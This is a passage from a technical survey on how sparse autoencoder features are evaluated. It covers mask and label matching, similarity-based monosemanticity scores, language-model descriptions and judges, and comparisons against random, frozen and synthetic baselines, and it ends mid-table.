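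The researchers' coverage score takes the best F1 that any feature achieves for each label and averages these scores over all labels. They tried activation thresholds from 0 to 90% of each feature's highest activation, and the best was usually no higher than 20%. The score sets no minimum F1 for counting a match, so a feature with an F1 of 0.49 contributes almost as much as one with 0.51.

A second score, board reconstruction, does have an acceptance threshold. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for a label. On 1,000 other games, they predict that the label's piece is on its square if any of these features is active, and compute F1 for the whole board. The threshold has to be strict because any one feature can trigger a prediction, so false positives from different features add up. Suppose ten features were all active on the same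 95 correct positions, and each was also active on five wrong positions that the others were not. Each feature would have a precision of 0.95, but their combined precision would be only 95/145, or about 0.66.

| Game and score | Best SAE result | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.99 |

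The low coverage can't be due to annotation errors, and the linear probes show that the information is present in the models. Most of it is also in the SAE features, but spread over groups of them. This supports the case for coalitions, and the groups aren't just fitting the games used to choose them, because the scores come from separate games. However, coverage weights every label equally, whereas reconstruction gives more weight to pieces that are often on their squares, so not all of the gap between 0.48 and 0.85 comes from combining features.

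The chess results also show how a strict precision threshold can admit features that represent something other than the label. A feature for a common arrangement of pieces could have near-perfect precision for each of three labels: a knight on f3, a pawn on e4 and a bishop on c4. The feature would help reconstruct all three positions on the board, but it would be wrong to call it a knight feature.

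## Judging features without a fixed list of concepts

A feature could respond consistently to a concept and still fail every test against masks or labels because the concept isn't on the list being used. For example, a list with one label per chess piece has no entry for a common arrangement of three pieces, even though that arrangement is a clear concept. Lists of visual concepts have similar gaps, such as the vertical rails that one unit in Mu and Andreas's study seemed to respond to.

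Researchers can evaluate a feature without a fixed list of concepts by checking whether the images that activate it have something in common. What counts as "in common" depends on the image encoder, language model or group of people used to compare the images, so their biases affect the scores.

### Measuring how alike the images are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score a feature by the similarity of the images that activate it. A separate image encoder $E$ turns each image into a vector, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

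$$s_{nm} = \frac{E(x_n) \cdot E(x_m)}{|E(x_n)|\,|E(x_m)|}$$

The researchers then rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If $\tilde{a}_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, the MonoSemanticity score is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

The score is a weighted average of the similarity between all pairs of images, where a pair has a large weight only if both images activate the feature strongly. Suppose a feature activates at 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of parrots and at 0.1 on a picture of a ruler. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.7 and the ruler has a similarity of 0 with both, the score is 0.56/0.98 = 0.57. An unweighted average would be 0.23. With the weights, there is also no need to choose an activation threshold or a fixed number of top images.

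Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's class-token vectors, with about 20 active features per image, and measured similarity with DINOv2. The table gives their results for Matryoshka SAEs at CLIP's last layer. The column headings give the ratio of SAE features to units in the layer. The lower two rows repeat the measurement with a smaller CLIP model as the encoder.

| Encoder and score | Original units | ×1 | ×4 | ×64 |
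|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, average | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| DINOv2, best / worst | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.82 / 0.01 | 0.89 / −0.03 | 1.00 / −0.12 |
| CLIP, average | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| CLIP, best / worst | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.85 / 0.41 | 0.89 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.09 |

About 90% of the features in the ×1 SAE scored higher than the original units, so the improvement doesn't depend on having more features than units. Sparser SAEs scored higher overall but reconstructed CLIP's vectors less well. The variance explained was 74.9% with 50 active features per image and 31.3% with one.

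### Dense units and rare features

The comparison puts the original units at a disadvantage, because they have some activation on nearly every image. Suppose a unit has a rescaled value of 1 on the 50 koalas among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 0.5 on everything else. There are 1,225 pairs of koala images and over a billion other pairs, so the koala pairs contribute about four millionths of the total weight. The unit's score would be close to the average similarity across all pairs of images, even though its 50 strongest images all show koalas.

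The original units' scores fit this explanation. Pach and colleagues report an average of 0.0135 at the last layer with a standard deviation of only 0.0002, so the score barely distinguishes one unit from another. Some units respond to unrelated things, such as one that responds to both cellphones and rulers, but the score doesn't show how many do. Keeping only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations, as in Network Dissection, would make the comparison fairer.

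The highest scores have the opposite problem, because they can come from very few images. The ×64 SAE has 49,152 features, so its average feature is active on about 20 of the 50,000 images, and some features must be active on far fewer. If a feature is active on only two images, its score is the similarity of that pair, which is close to 1 for near-duplicates and can be slightly negative for unrelated pictures. This may be why the best score rises and the worst score falls as the dictionary grows. Pach and colleagues take the rising best score as a sign that wider SAEs find more monosemantic features, but the highest of many noisy values would rise anyway as more are added.

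### Similar pictures and single concepts

The score can also rank features in the wrong order. Suppose a feature is equally active on $m$ groups of images of the same size. If two images from the same group have an average similarity of $s_w$ and two from different groups have an average similarity of $s_b$, then for large groups

$$\text{MS} \approx \frac{s_w}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) s_b$$

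For example, a dog feature active on ten breeds, with $s_w = 0.7$ and $s_b = 0.3$, would score 0.34. A feature active on koalas and ice hockey, with $s_w = 0.7$ and $s_b = 0.05$, would score 0.38. The feature with two unrelated meanings therefore scores higher than the one with a single broad meaning.

Small objects are also at a disadvantage because the encoder compares whole images. An umbrella feature could score low because its images show streets, beaches and gardens that otherwise look nothing alike, while a tennis match feature would score high from the courts alone. The score doesn't account for images a feature misses, so a feature active on a tenth of koala images can score as high as one active on all of them. Such scores can also fail to separate trained SAEs from untrained ones.

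Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement with 1,000 pairs of features and 71 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each pair, three workers saw the 16 ImageNet images that most strongly activated each feature and chose the set that looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The majority chose the higher-scoring feature 82.8% of the time, averaged over gaps in score from 0 to 0.9. Agreement was 56.6% for gaps under 0.1 (guessing would give 50%) and 100% for gaps above 0.8.

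The researchers balanced the pairs so that large gaps in score were common, but most features in an SAE have scores that are closer together. In the better SAEs in the study, the scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, so two randomly chosen features would differ by about 0.2 on average if the scores followed a bell curve. For gaps between 0.1 and 0.3, people agreed with the score on roughly two-thirds of pairs. The score is therefore better for separating very good features from very bad ones than for ranking the features in between.

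The workers were also asked mainly about similarity. Their answers support using DINOv2's vectors to measure how alike pictures look to people, but they don't show that people could name the concept or that it is an object.

### Changing the encoder

A feature's score depends on the image encoder used to compute it. With DINOv2, the average original unit scores 0.01 and the average feature in the ×4 SAE scores 0.23. With the smaller CLIP model, these averages are 0.48 and 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject the average SAE feature with DINOv2 but accept it with CLIP, even though the features and images are the same.

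The SAEs' raw advantage over the original units is smaller when CLIP measures similarity (0.14) than when DINOv2 does (0.22), and Pach and colleagues describe it as less distinct. But the original units score closer to 1 with CLIP, which leaves less room for improvement. As a share of that room, the SAE's gain is larger with CLIP (27%) than with DINOv2 (22%).

The choice of encoder seems to affect the scale of the scores much more than the ranking of features. In the user study, the CLIP-based score matched people's choices about as often as the DINOv2-based one. We can therefore be more confident when comparing features or SAEs scored with the same encoder than when comparing scores from studies that used different encoders.

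### Writing a description and testing it

A similarity score doesn't give the feature a name. Researchers can get one from a language model, usually in four steps:

1. Collect the inputs that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask a model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give only the description to a judge, which predicts the feature's activation on inputs that the first model didn't see.
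4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use a version of this for language models. The judge predicts whether a feature is active on each of $M$ pieces of text, and the score is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if the feature is active on text $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the prediction.

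A feature description's score depends heavily on the test inputs. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) give the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of a text collection. A random sample will probably contain neither. The description "Socrates" then gets a perfect score even though it leaves out Los Angeles, because the judge correctly predicts that the feature is inactive on every input.

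Adding more active inputs solves that problem, but a vague description can still score well unless the inactive inputs include near misses. Suppose we test a dog feature on ten images that activate it and ten random images that don't, two of which show other animals. The description "dog" gets all 20 right, and "animal" gets 18. If the ten inactive images had been cats, horses and foxes, "animal" would have got only ten right, the same as guessing.

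Predicting only whether a feature is active also ignores how active it is. Zhang and Wang instead give the judge a feature's description and three inputs with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank the inputs by activation without seeing the values. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. In a test with 80 artificial features, they compared each correct description with one that swapped the medium and high cases. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features on the ranking test, for 67 on an older test in which the judge predicts activation on a fixed scale, and for at most 22 on tests of whether the feature is active.

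### Testing a description on generated images

For vision models, an image generator can supply examples of almost anything a description might mention. *CoSy* (Kopf et al., 2024) generates images from a unit's description and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. If the description is right, the generated images should activate the unit more.

*LINE* (2026), which presents an iterative way of describing units with language models, explains the two scores that CoSy uses. One is the AUC of the generated images against the ordinary ones. The other is the difference between the average activations, divided by the standard deviation on the ordinary images:

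$$\frac{\text{mean}(A_{\text{generated}}) - \text{mean}(A_{\text{control}})}{\text{std}(A_{\text{control}})}$$

The second score is hard to interpret for sparse features. Suppose every activation is either 0 or 1. If a feature is active on 30% of the ordinary photographs and on every generated image, its score is 0.7/0.46 = 1.5. If another feature is active on only 0.1% of the ordinary photographs and 5% of the generated images, its score is 0.049/0.032, which is also 1.5. A fixed acceptance threshold would treat the two features the same, even though the second feature's description fails for 19 out of 20 generated images.

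CoSy can also give high scores to descriptions that are too narrow. If a feature is active on all dogs, images generated from the word "poodle" will activate it reliably. The prediction test would catch this mistake, because a judge given only the word "poodle" would not predict that the feature is active on other breeds. The description "animal" can pass an easy prediction test but would do worse on CoSy, because many of the generated animals wouldn't be dogs. Running both tests would be better than running either alone.

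Generated images have their own biases. If a generator nearly always draws umbrellas in the rain, a feature that responds to rain will activate on its umbrella images, and the description "umbrella" will appear correct. Methods like *LINE*, which generates images of candidate concepts while it searches for a description, also risk circularity, because a quirk of the generator could make the same wrong description look right in both the search and the test.

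In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe features without using example images. They activate a feature while a vision-language model looks at an empty picture, and ask the model what it sees. They get their best descriptions by combining this method with the images that activate the feature most strongly.

### Ratings from a language model

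Mencattini and colleagues skipped the prediction step and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rate the activation maps. For each annotated class, they took the feature with the highest F1 and found the seven held-out images where its total activation was highest. They gave Claude each image next to a copy with the active region in red, but withheld the class, the feature's F1 and which SAE the feature came from.

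For each set of seven images, Claude wrote a short description and gave two scores from 1 to 10. The monosemanticity score is 10 if the active region shows the same clear concept in all seven images, and 4 or 5 if only about half of them share a concept. The map quality score depends on how completely, tightly and consistently the active region covers the object. There were 1,056 sets from 132 ADE20K classes and 1,368 from 171 COCO-Stuff classes.

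The spatial SAEs scored higher than ordinary ones on both ratings, for all four SAE types and on both data sets. On COCO-Stuff, map quality rose by 0.34 to 0.74 points and monosemanticity by 0.14 to 0.73, which are modest gains on a ten-point scale. The researchers rated one training run of each SAE and used one rater, so the error bars cover only variation between classes. Two sets happened to be rated twice and got identical scores, but two repeats are weak evidence of reliability.

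Claude judges map quality against the concept in its own description, not against a mask. Suppose the best feature for "bed" is active only on pillows. Its overlap with bed masks is poor, but it can get a 10 if Claude describes it as "pillows". That score is reasonable if we want to know whether the feature has *some* clear meaning, which a fixed list can't show, but it isn't evidence for a bed feature.

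The rubric favours features that highlight whole, familiar objects. Fel and colleagues' contour features can't cover an object completely, and their "Elsewhere" features would do even worse, since a map that mostly misses the visible object gets a 2 or 3. Both kinds of feature can have a consistent meaning, but a rater who looks for an object under the red area is unlikely to find that meaning.

Claude doesn't see the list of classes, but Mencattini and colleagues still used it to choose which features to rate. They rated at most 171 of the 3,072 features in each dictionary, those that best matched an annotated class. The ratings therefore can't show how many of the other features have a clear meaning that nobody annotated.

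### Asking people to predict

In the user study for the MonoSemanticity score, people judged how similar images looked. A harder test is whether they can predict how a unit will respond. Borowski et al. and Zimmermann et al. ran such experiments in 2021, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) summarises them. Borowski et al. first showed participants synthetic images optimised to activate a unit as much or as little as possible. Participants then had to choose which of two photographs activates the unit strongly.

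People did better than chance, so the synthetic images gave them some information about the unit. But both groups of researchers found that people predicted better from ordinary photographs that activate the unit strongly. *Don't trust your eyes* offers a possible reason. One image classifier processes the synthetic images for last-layer units along very different paths from photographs through most of the network. The synthetic images may therefore show what can activate a unit without showing what usually does.

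*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested whether people understand the units of larger models better, and found no practically relevant differences between any of the models it compared. There was good reason to expect an improvement, because a larger model has room to give more features a unit of their own. The result supports the case for methods such as SAEs, which look for features in directions other than the original units, but the experiment didn't test SAE features.

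Choosing between two photographs is also a fairly coarse test. A participant who has noticed only "something furry" will choose correctly between a dog and a bridge but would struggle with a dog and a cat. As with the judge in the description test, success depends on how similar the alternatives are, so the percentage of correct answers means little unless we know what the alternatives were.

### What the strongest images leave out

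Most of these methods start from the images that activate a feature most strongly, but images that activate it weakly can look very different. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, use two purity scores that can help show how different. For each feature, they found the ImageNet class that activates it most often. Binary purity is the share of the feature's active images that belong to this class. Weighted purity is the same share, with each image weighted by activation strength.

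| Model | Active features per image | Binary purity | Weighted purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| CLIP | 128 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 32 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 128 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

These are averages for ordinary TopK SAEs. Weighted purity is higher in every row, so a feature's strong activations are more consistent than its weak ones. In the last row, it is more than three times as high. A gallery of top images from such an SAE would make its features look much cleaner than they are over their full range. Jacquier and colleagues therefore also show images from the middle and bottom of a feature's range. This is easy to do and would improve most galleries.

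The purity values are low partly because the average feature is active on more images than a class contains. The SAEs have 8,192 features, so with 32 active per image, the average feature is active on about 195 of the 50,000 validation images. Each class has only 50 images, so such a feature can't have a binary purity above 0.26. With 128 active features per image, the limit is 0.06. Some features are active less often than average, so the mean purity can be higher than these limits. A feature active on all dog images and no others would also have low purity, because the labels are breeds. Purity is therefore a poor test of whether a feature has one meaning, though it works well for comparing strong and weak activations.

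### The features that contribute most

Averaging over features gives a feature that is active on three images in a million the same weight as one that supplies a tenth of the activation on every image. Zhang and Wang argue that this is the wrong way to judge an SAE if we want to use its features to explain what a model does. In their framework, the features should form a set of "atomic interpretable units" that ideally match concepts one to one. Each feature should have one meaning, no two should share a meaning, every important concept should have a feature, no feature should be permanently inactive, and only a few should be active at once.

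To find the features that matter most, they compute each feature's share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

They call the average of this share the feature's dominance. They then ran the three-way ranking test on over 28,000 features from more than 600 SAEs, all trained on language models. The judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the highest dominance, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger for some designs. In BatchTopK SAEs, the figure was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap.

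The overall difference of 2.3 points is small, and 35% of the SAEs didn't show it. Its direction still matters, because anyone using an SAE would hope that the most important features are also the clearest.

The dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang call two features redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is above 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Some redundant pairs divide one direction between different contexts, which the researchers call feature sharding. In one SAE, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" had a decoder similarity of 0.74. In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times.

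We don't know whether this also happens in vision models, but if it does, it could make the scores in this section misleading. An SAE might have one feature for dogs on grass and another for dogs on sofas, with nearly the same direction. Each feature's images would be more alike than those of a single dog feature, so splitting the concept would raise the MonoSemanticity score. Each feature would also be easy to describe. Only comparing the features with each other would show that the SAE had represented one concept twice.

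### Interpretability and usefulness

A feature with a clear description may still not be useful. Wang and colleagues compared the average description score of each of 90 SAEs from three language models with how well its features could steer the model. To steer a model, they added a feature's direction to its activations to make it write about the matching concept. A language model then rated the texts on whether they contained the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

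Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. It would be 1 if the rankings agreed completely, 0 if they were unrelated and −1 if they were opposite. A $\tau$ of 0.30 means that if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with the better descriptions will also be better at steering about 65% of the time. The connection was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a $\tau$ of 0.54, and there was no clear connection for those with more than 500 active features.

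Many features barely affect the output, which could weaken the connection between interpretability and steering. Wang and colleagues therefore selected features that strongly change the model's next-word prediction when amplified. This improved steering by about half over the best earlier selection method, but the connection fell to around zero among the selected features.

The study ranks whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether an individual feature with a good description is likely to steer well. Steering is also only one use of features. Someone who wants to find photographs of dogs needs a feature that detects dogs, whether or not it changes any output. Still, Pach and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in a vision-language model, where a feature for golden retrievers could make the model write about dogs of any kind. They suggest that the language part of the model may not distinguish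 breeds as finely as the SAE does. If so, "golden retriever" would correctly describe the images that activate the feature but would describe its effect too narrowly.

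## Tests in which the right answer is known

A feature that doesn't represent any particular concept can still score well against masks, labels or descriptions, and with ordinary photographs we rarely know which features these are. Some tests avoid this problem by using cases where the researcher knows the right answer in advance. Either there is little or nothing to find, so a good score is a false alarm, or the researcher has built the data and knows every concept in it.

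### How often luck produces a match

Suppose a feature that has nothing to do with dogs has a probability of 1 in 10,000 of passing the acceptance threshold for "dog". If we search $n$ such features, and they are independent, at least one passes with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

| Features searched | Chance that at least one passes | Classes out of 150 with a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.3% | 2 |
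| 4,096 | 34% | 50 |
| 16,384 | 81% | 121 |

An acceptance threshold that produces few false matches with a small dictionary can therefore produce them for most of ADE20K's classes with a large dictionary. Real features aren't independent, because near-copies pass or fail together, so fewer classes would get a false match than the table shows, but those classes would each get several.

A probability of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for a small test set. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a dog, and a feature is active on 10 photographs chosen at random. To reach an F1 of 0.3, the feature has to be active on at least three of the dog photographs, which happens about once in 12,000 tries. With 10,000 photographs and the same rates, it would have to be active on at least 30 of the 100 dog photographs when the expected number is one, which practically never happens. High scores by chance are therefore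 most likely for rare concepts, because even a large data set contains few examples of them.

Choosing the feature on one set of images and scoring it on another removes this kind of luck. The feature that fired on three dogs by chance has an expected F1 of about 0.01 on new photographs. Near-duplicates and patches of the same photograph must not be divided between the two sets.

Testing on held-out images doesn't rule out matches that are real but misleading. A feature for tennis courts will still predict "sports ball" in any new sample of COCO, because courts and balls often appear together. The test also can't show whether the SAE had to learn anything to get its score, which requires comparing it with a baseline that has learned less.

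### Four baselines

Researchers can put randomness in four different places, and each choice rules out a different explanation of a good score.

| Baseline | What stays real | What a clearly higher score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random activations | The images and labels | Luck and activity rates explain the score |
| Random SAE on a trained model | The model's vectors | Any sparse set of projections would do as well |
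| Trained SAE on a random model | The images and the SAE's training | The images explain the score without anything the model learned |
| Shuffled labels or masks | The features and each concept's prevalence | The search finds equally good matches for meaningless labels |

An SAE with random weights still receives informative vectors when it is applied to a trained model, so the test is not free of information. Suppose those vectors have 1,024 entries and one direction separates dogs from everything else. The cosine similarity between a random direction and the dog direction has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.03$. The closest of 128 random directions will have a similarity of about 0.08, and the closest of 16,384 about 0.125.

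Even values this small can be enough for a match. If dogs lie ten standard deviations from other pictures along the dog direction, and the vectors vary equally in all directions, then dogs lie 1.25 standard deviations from other pictures along the best of the 16,384 random features. With an activation threshold that only 1% of other pictures exceed, that feature would be active on about 14% of dogs, and the best of 128 would be active on about 6%. Because this signal is real, it will reappear on new photographs.

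A random SAE's score measures how much of a concept we can recover from the model's vectors without learning a dictionary, so it is not the score expected by chance. If a trained SAE only equals that score for "dog", the matched feature may still track dogs, but training the SAE did not improve the match.

Shuffled labels give a chance level and can also be used to set the acceptance threshold. The researcher randomly reassigns the "dog" labels among the images, repeats the whole search, and records the best score that any feature reaches. After a thousand repetitions, the score that only 5% of these searches exceed can serve as the threshold. This threshold accounts for the dictionary size, the features' activity rates and any near-copies among them, because each shuffled search uses the same features as the real one.

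Swapping whole masks between photographs is better than moving patches individually, because neighbouring patches resemble each other. Swapping also keeps each object's typical position. A feature that is active along the top of every picture will still score well against swapped sky masks, which shows that position explains part of its score on the correct masks.

### Which scores notice an untrained SAE

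Klotz and colleagues compared their trained SAEs with random activations and an untrained TopK SAE on CLIP vectors. They tested their own scores and three from earlier work. The first, MonoSemanticity, measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature. The second, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), uses a predictor trained to relate features to labelled attributes. The third, CKNNA, measures whether images that are close together in CLIP's space stay close after the SAE encodes them.

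| Score | With an untrained SAE | With random activations |
|---|---|---|
| F1 matching, single features or coalitions | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Near zero | Near zero |
| MonoSemanticity | Little change | Little change |
| FMS | Little change on birds, but not on COCO | Little change on birds, but not on COCO |
| CKNNA | Higher | Lower |

TAPAScore, which measures whether matched features respond in the right direction when an image editor changes the concept, separated the conditions most strongly.

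Random projections tend to preserve distances, so an untrained SAE may well keep CLIP's neighbourhoods more intact than a trained one that has reorganised the vectors. This could explain the rise in CKNNA. If so, the metric is working as intended, but it would be a mistake to read it as a score for meaning.

The monosemanticity scores can be defended in a similar way. Klotz and colleagues point out that the scores were not designed to rate a whole SAE, and that they used the average over all features as a stand-in for such a rating. That average could stay unchanged even if a few hundred features were excellent. The result is a reason not to rank SAEs by their average MonoSemanticity, but it is weaker evidence against using the score to find the clearest features within one SAE.

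Pach and colleagues found that SAE features scored far higher than CLIP's original units, but some of that improvement could come from sparsity alone. The original units are active on nearly every image. Even an untrained TopK SAE is sparse, and images that share one of its active features are alike at least along that feature's direction.

### Larger dictionaries match more by default

The untrained SAE's matching scores also rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. Klotz and colleagues saw this on both birds and COCO, with both CLIP and DINOv2, and for both single features and coalitions. Subtracting the untrained score is meant to remove this inflation.

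After the subtraction, some trained SAEs had learned nothing useful by this measure. JumpReLU SAEs trained on DINOv2 vectors from COCO scored close to zero with 128 and 256 features, and approached the scores of the other types only with 512 or more. On birds, single features chosen by activation strength scored below the untrained baseline.

The difference between trained and untrained scores does not show what share of the possible improvement an SAE achieved. Trained and untrained scores of 0.40 and 0.10 give the same difference as 0.80 and 0.50, although the first SAE closed a third of the gap to a perfect score and the second closed 60% of it. Averaging over labels also hides which labels any feature could match. A feature that is active on every image has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ for a concept that appears in a fraction $p$ of images, which is 0.02 for a concept in 1% of images and 0.67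 for one in half of them. An acceptance threshold of 0.5 would accept this feature for the second concept, even though it carries no information. Subtracting the baseline separately for each label would make such cases visible.

Oikarinen and colleagues test a score by keeping the feature fixed, damaging the labels, and checking whether the score changes. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the images that show a dog, 1% of the total, and we delete half of the dog labels. Its precision falls to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.67. Recall stays at 1, because the feature is still active on every image that has kept its label. The AUC, with ties counted as half, falls only to 0.997, because the wrongly unlabelled dogs are such a small share of the unlabelled images. If a score barely changes when half the labels are deleted, it can't be used to distinguish "dog" from a label that covers only half of all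 dogs.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

An SAE with random weights throughout is an easy opponent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used harder ones, in which one part stays random or nearly so while training adjusts the rest:

- A frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when each feature should be active.
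- A soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- A frozen encoder ties each feature's activation to a random projection of the input, so that only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.

Most of the experiments used language models. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a property of a text, such as its language or topic, and guessing gives 0.50. The editing score is high if changing feature values can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering other facts about Paris.

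| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 features of each SAE and predict from the descriptions which texts activate them. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

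"Match" is too strong for these numbers. The comparison takes the best baseline separately for each score, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The soft-frozen SAE edits as well as the trained one but is worse at probing, while the frozen decoder probes as well but is worse at editing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Three runs per SAE are too few for the remaining comparisons to show that the scores are equal.

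The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any random starting direction. That is correct, but a feature doesn't need to be so close to be useful. Take a random starting direction $\mathbf{r}$, a dog direction $\mathbf{g}$ perpendicular to it, and the mixture

$$\mathbf{w} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{g}$$

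A feature of length 1 can satisfy the constraint and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the dog direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Even with the limit tightened from 0.8 to 0.95, a feature could still reach 0.31. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore still learn a lot, so its good scores don't show that random directions are enough.

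The frozen encoder is the baseline most relevant to whether a feature stands for dogs, because random numbers determine where each of its features is active. Only about 30% of its features had descriptions that predicted activity with an accuracy above 0.7, well below the share for the trained SAE. This was despite the test being easy, since the inactive examples were randomly chosen texts.

The study offers little evidence on vision. The researchers took trained SAEs for four layers of CLIP, made copies with random weights, and compared images at several levels of activation for features that are active on fewer than 0.1% of images. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers judged this by eye and reported no scores. The comparison still supports the advice to show a gallery from a random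 SAE next to any gallery from a trained one, because readers who see only the trained features can't tell how coherent random ones would look.

### SAEs trained on random models

An SAE can find features even in an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and another had Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of a word's vector each time the word appeared.

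A language model then described 100 features per SAE and judged, from each description, whether markers in a text had been placed on the words that activate the feature. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models.

A likely reason is that text already has the structure an SAE looks for. Each word is rare, and a random network gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it. "Active on the word *river*" is an accurate description and easy to test, but it says nothing about what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different words. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on word $t$, the entropy is

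$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

which is 0 for a feature that responds to one word and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. Features of the trained models had higher entropy at later layers. Features of the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few words, so there was a difference between the two that the description scores had missed.

Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't prove success, not that SAEs fail on trained models. Their result also doesn't hold in the board-game experiments, where SAEs did considerably better on trained models than on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits an SAE, whereas a useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare.

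Photographs probably lie between the two cases. A vision transformer with random weights still receives the pixels, and almost any weights will produce similar vectors for patches of clear sky. An SAE trained on those vectors could easily have a feature for smooth blue patches that overlaps well with sky masks. The same could happen with grass and water. Random weights seem much less likely to group chairs of different shapes and colours. An SAE trained on a random vision model would therefore be a useful baseline for mask scores, particularly if researchers reported its scores for each class.

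### Data built from known features

To test whether an SAE has found all the features in the data, researchers generate vectors from features they have chosen. Baselines can't show this, although they can show that a score is too easy to reach.

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. They set up four types of SAE to match the data, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, and compared each true direction with the most similar learned one. When all true features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a learned counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

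The researchers then made some features thousands of times more common than others, as in real data. TopK's recovery fell to 43%. The other three types recovered 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. All four types explained about 71% of the variance.

Reconstruction of 67% may not be good here, because the true directions with the right strengths would explain nearly all the variance. The three failing SAEs were therefore far from the best solution, although perhaps no encoder can find those strengths exactly. With a real model, nobody knows what the best solution would score, so 67% could look like a success.

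A second benchmark, SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), uses features that are correlated with one another. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four SAE types on it. Recovery is the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest learned feature, averaged over the true features.

| SAE type | Variance explained, 20 active | Recovery, 20 active | Variance explained, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
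|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
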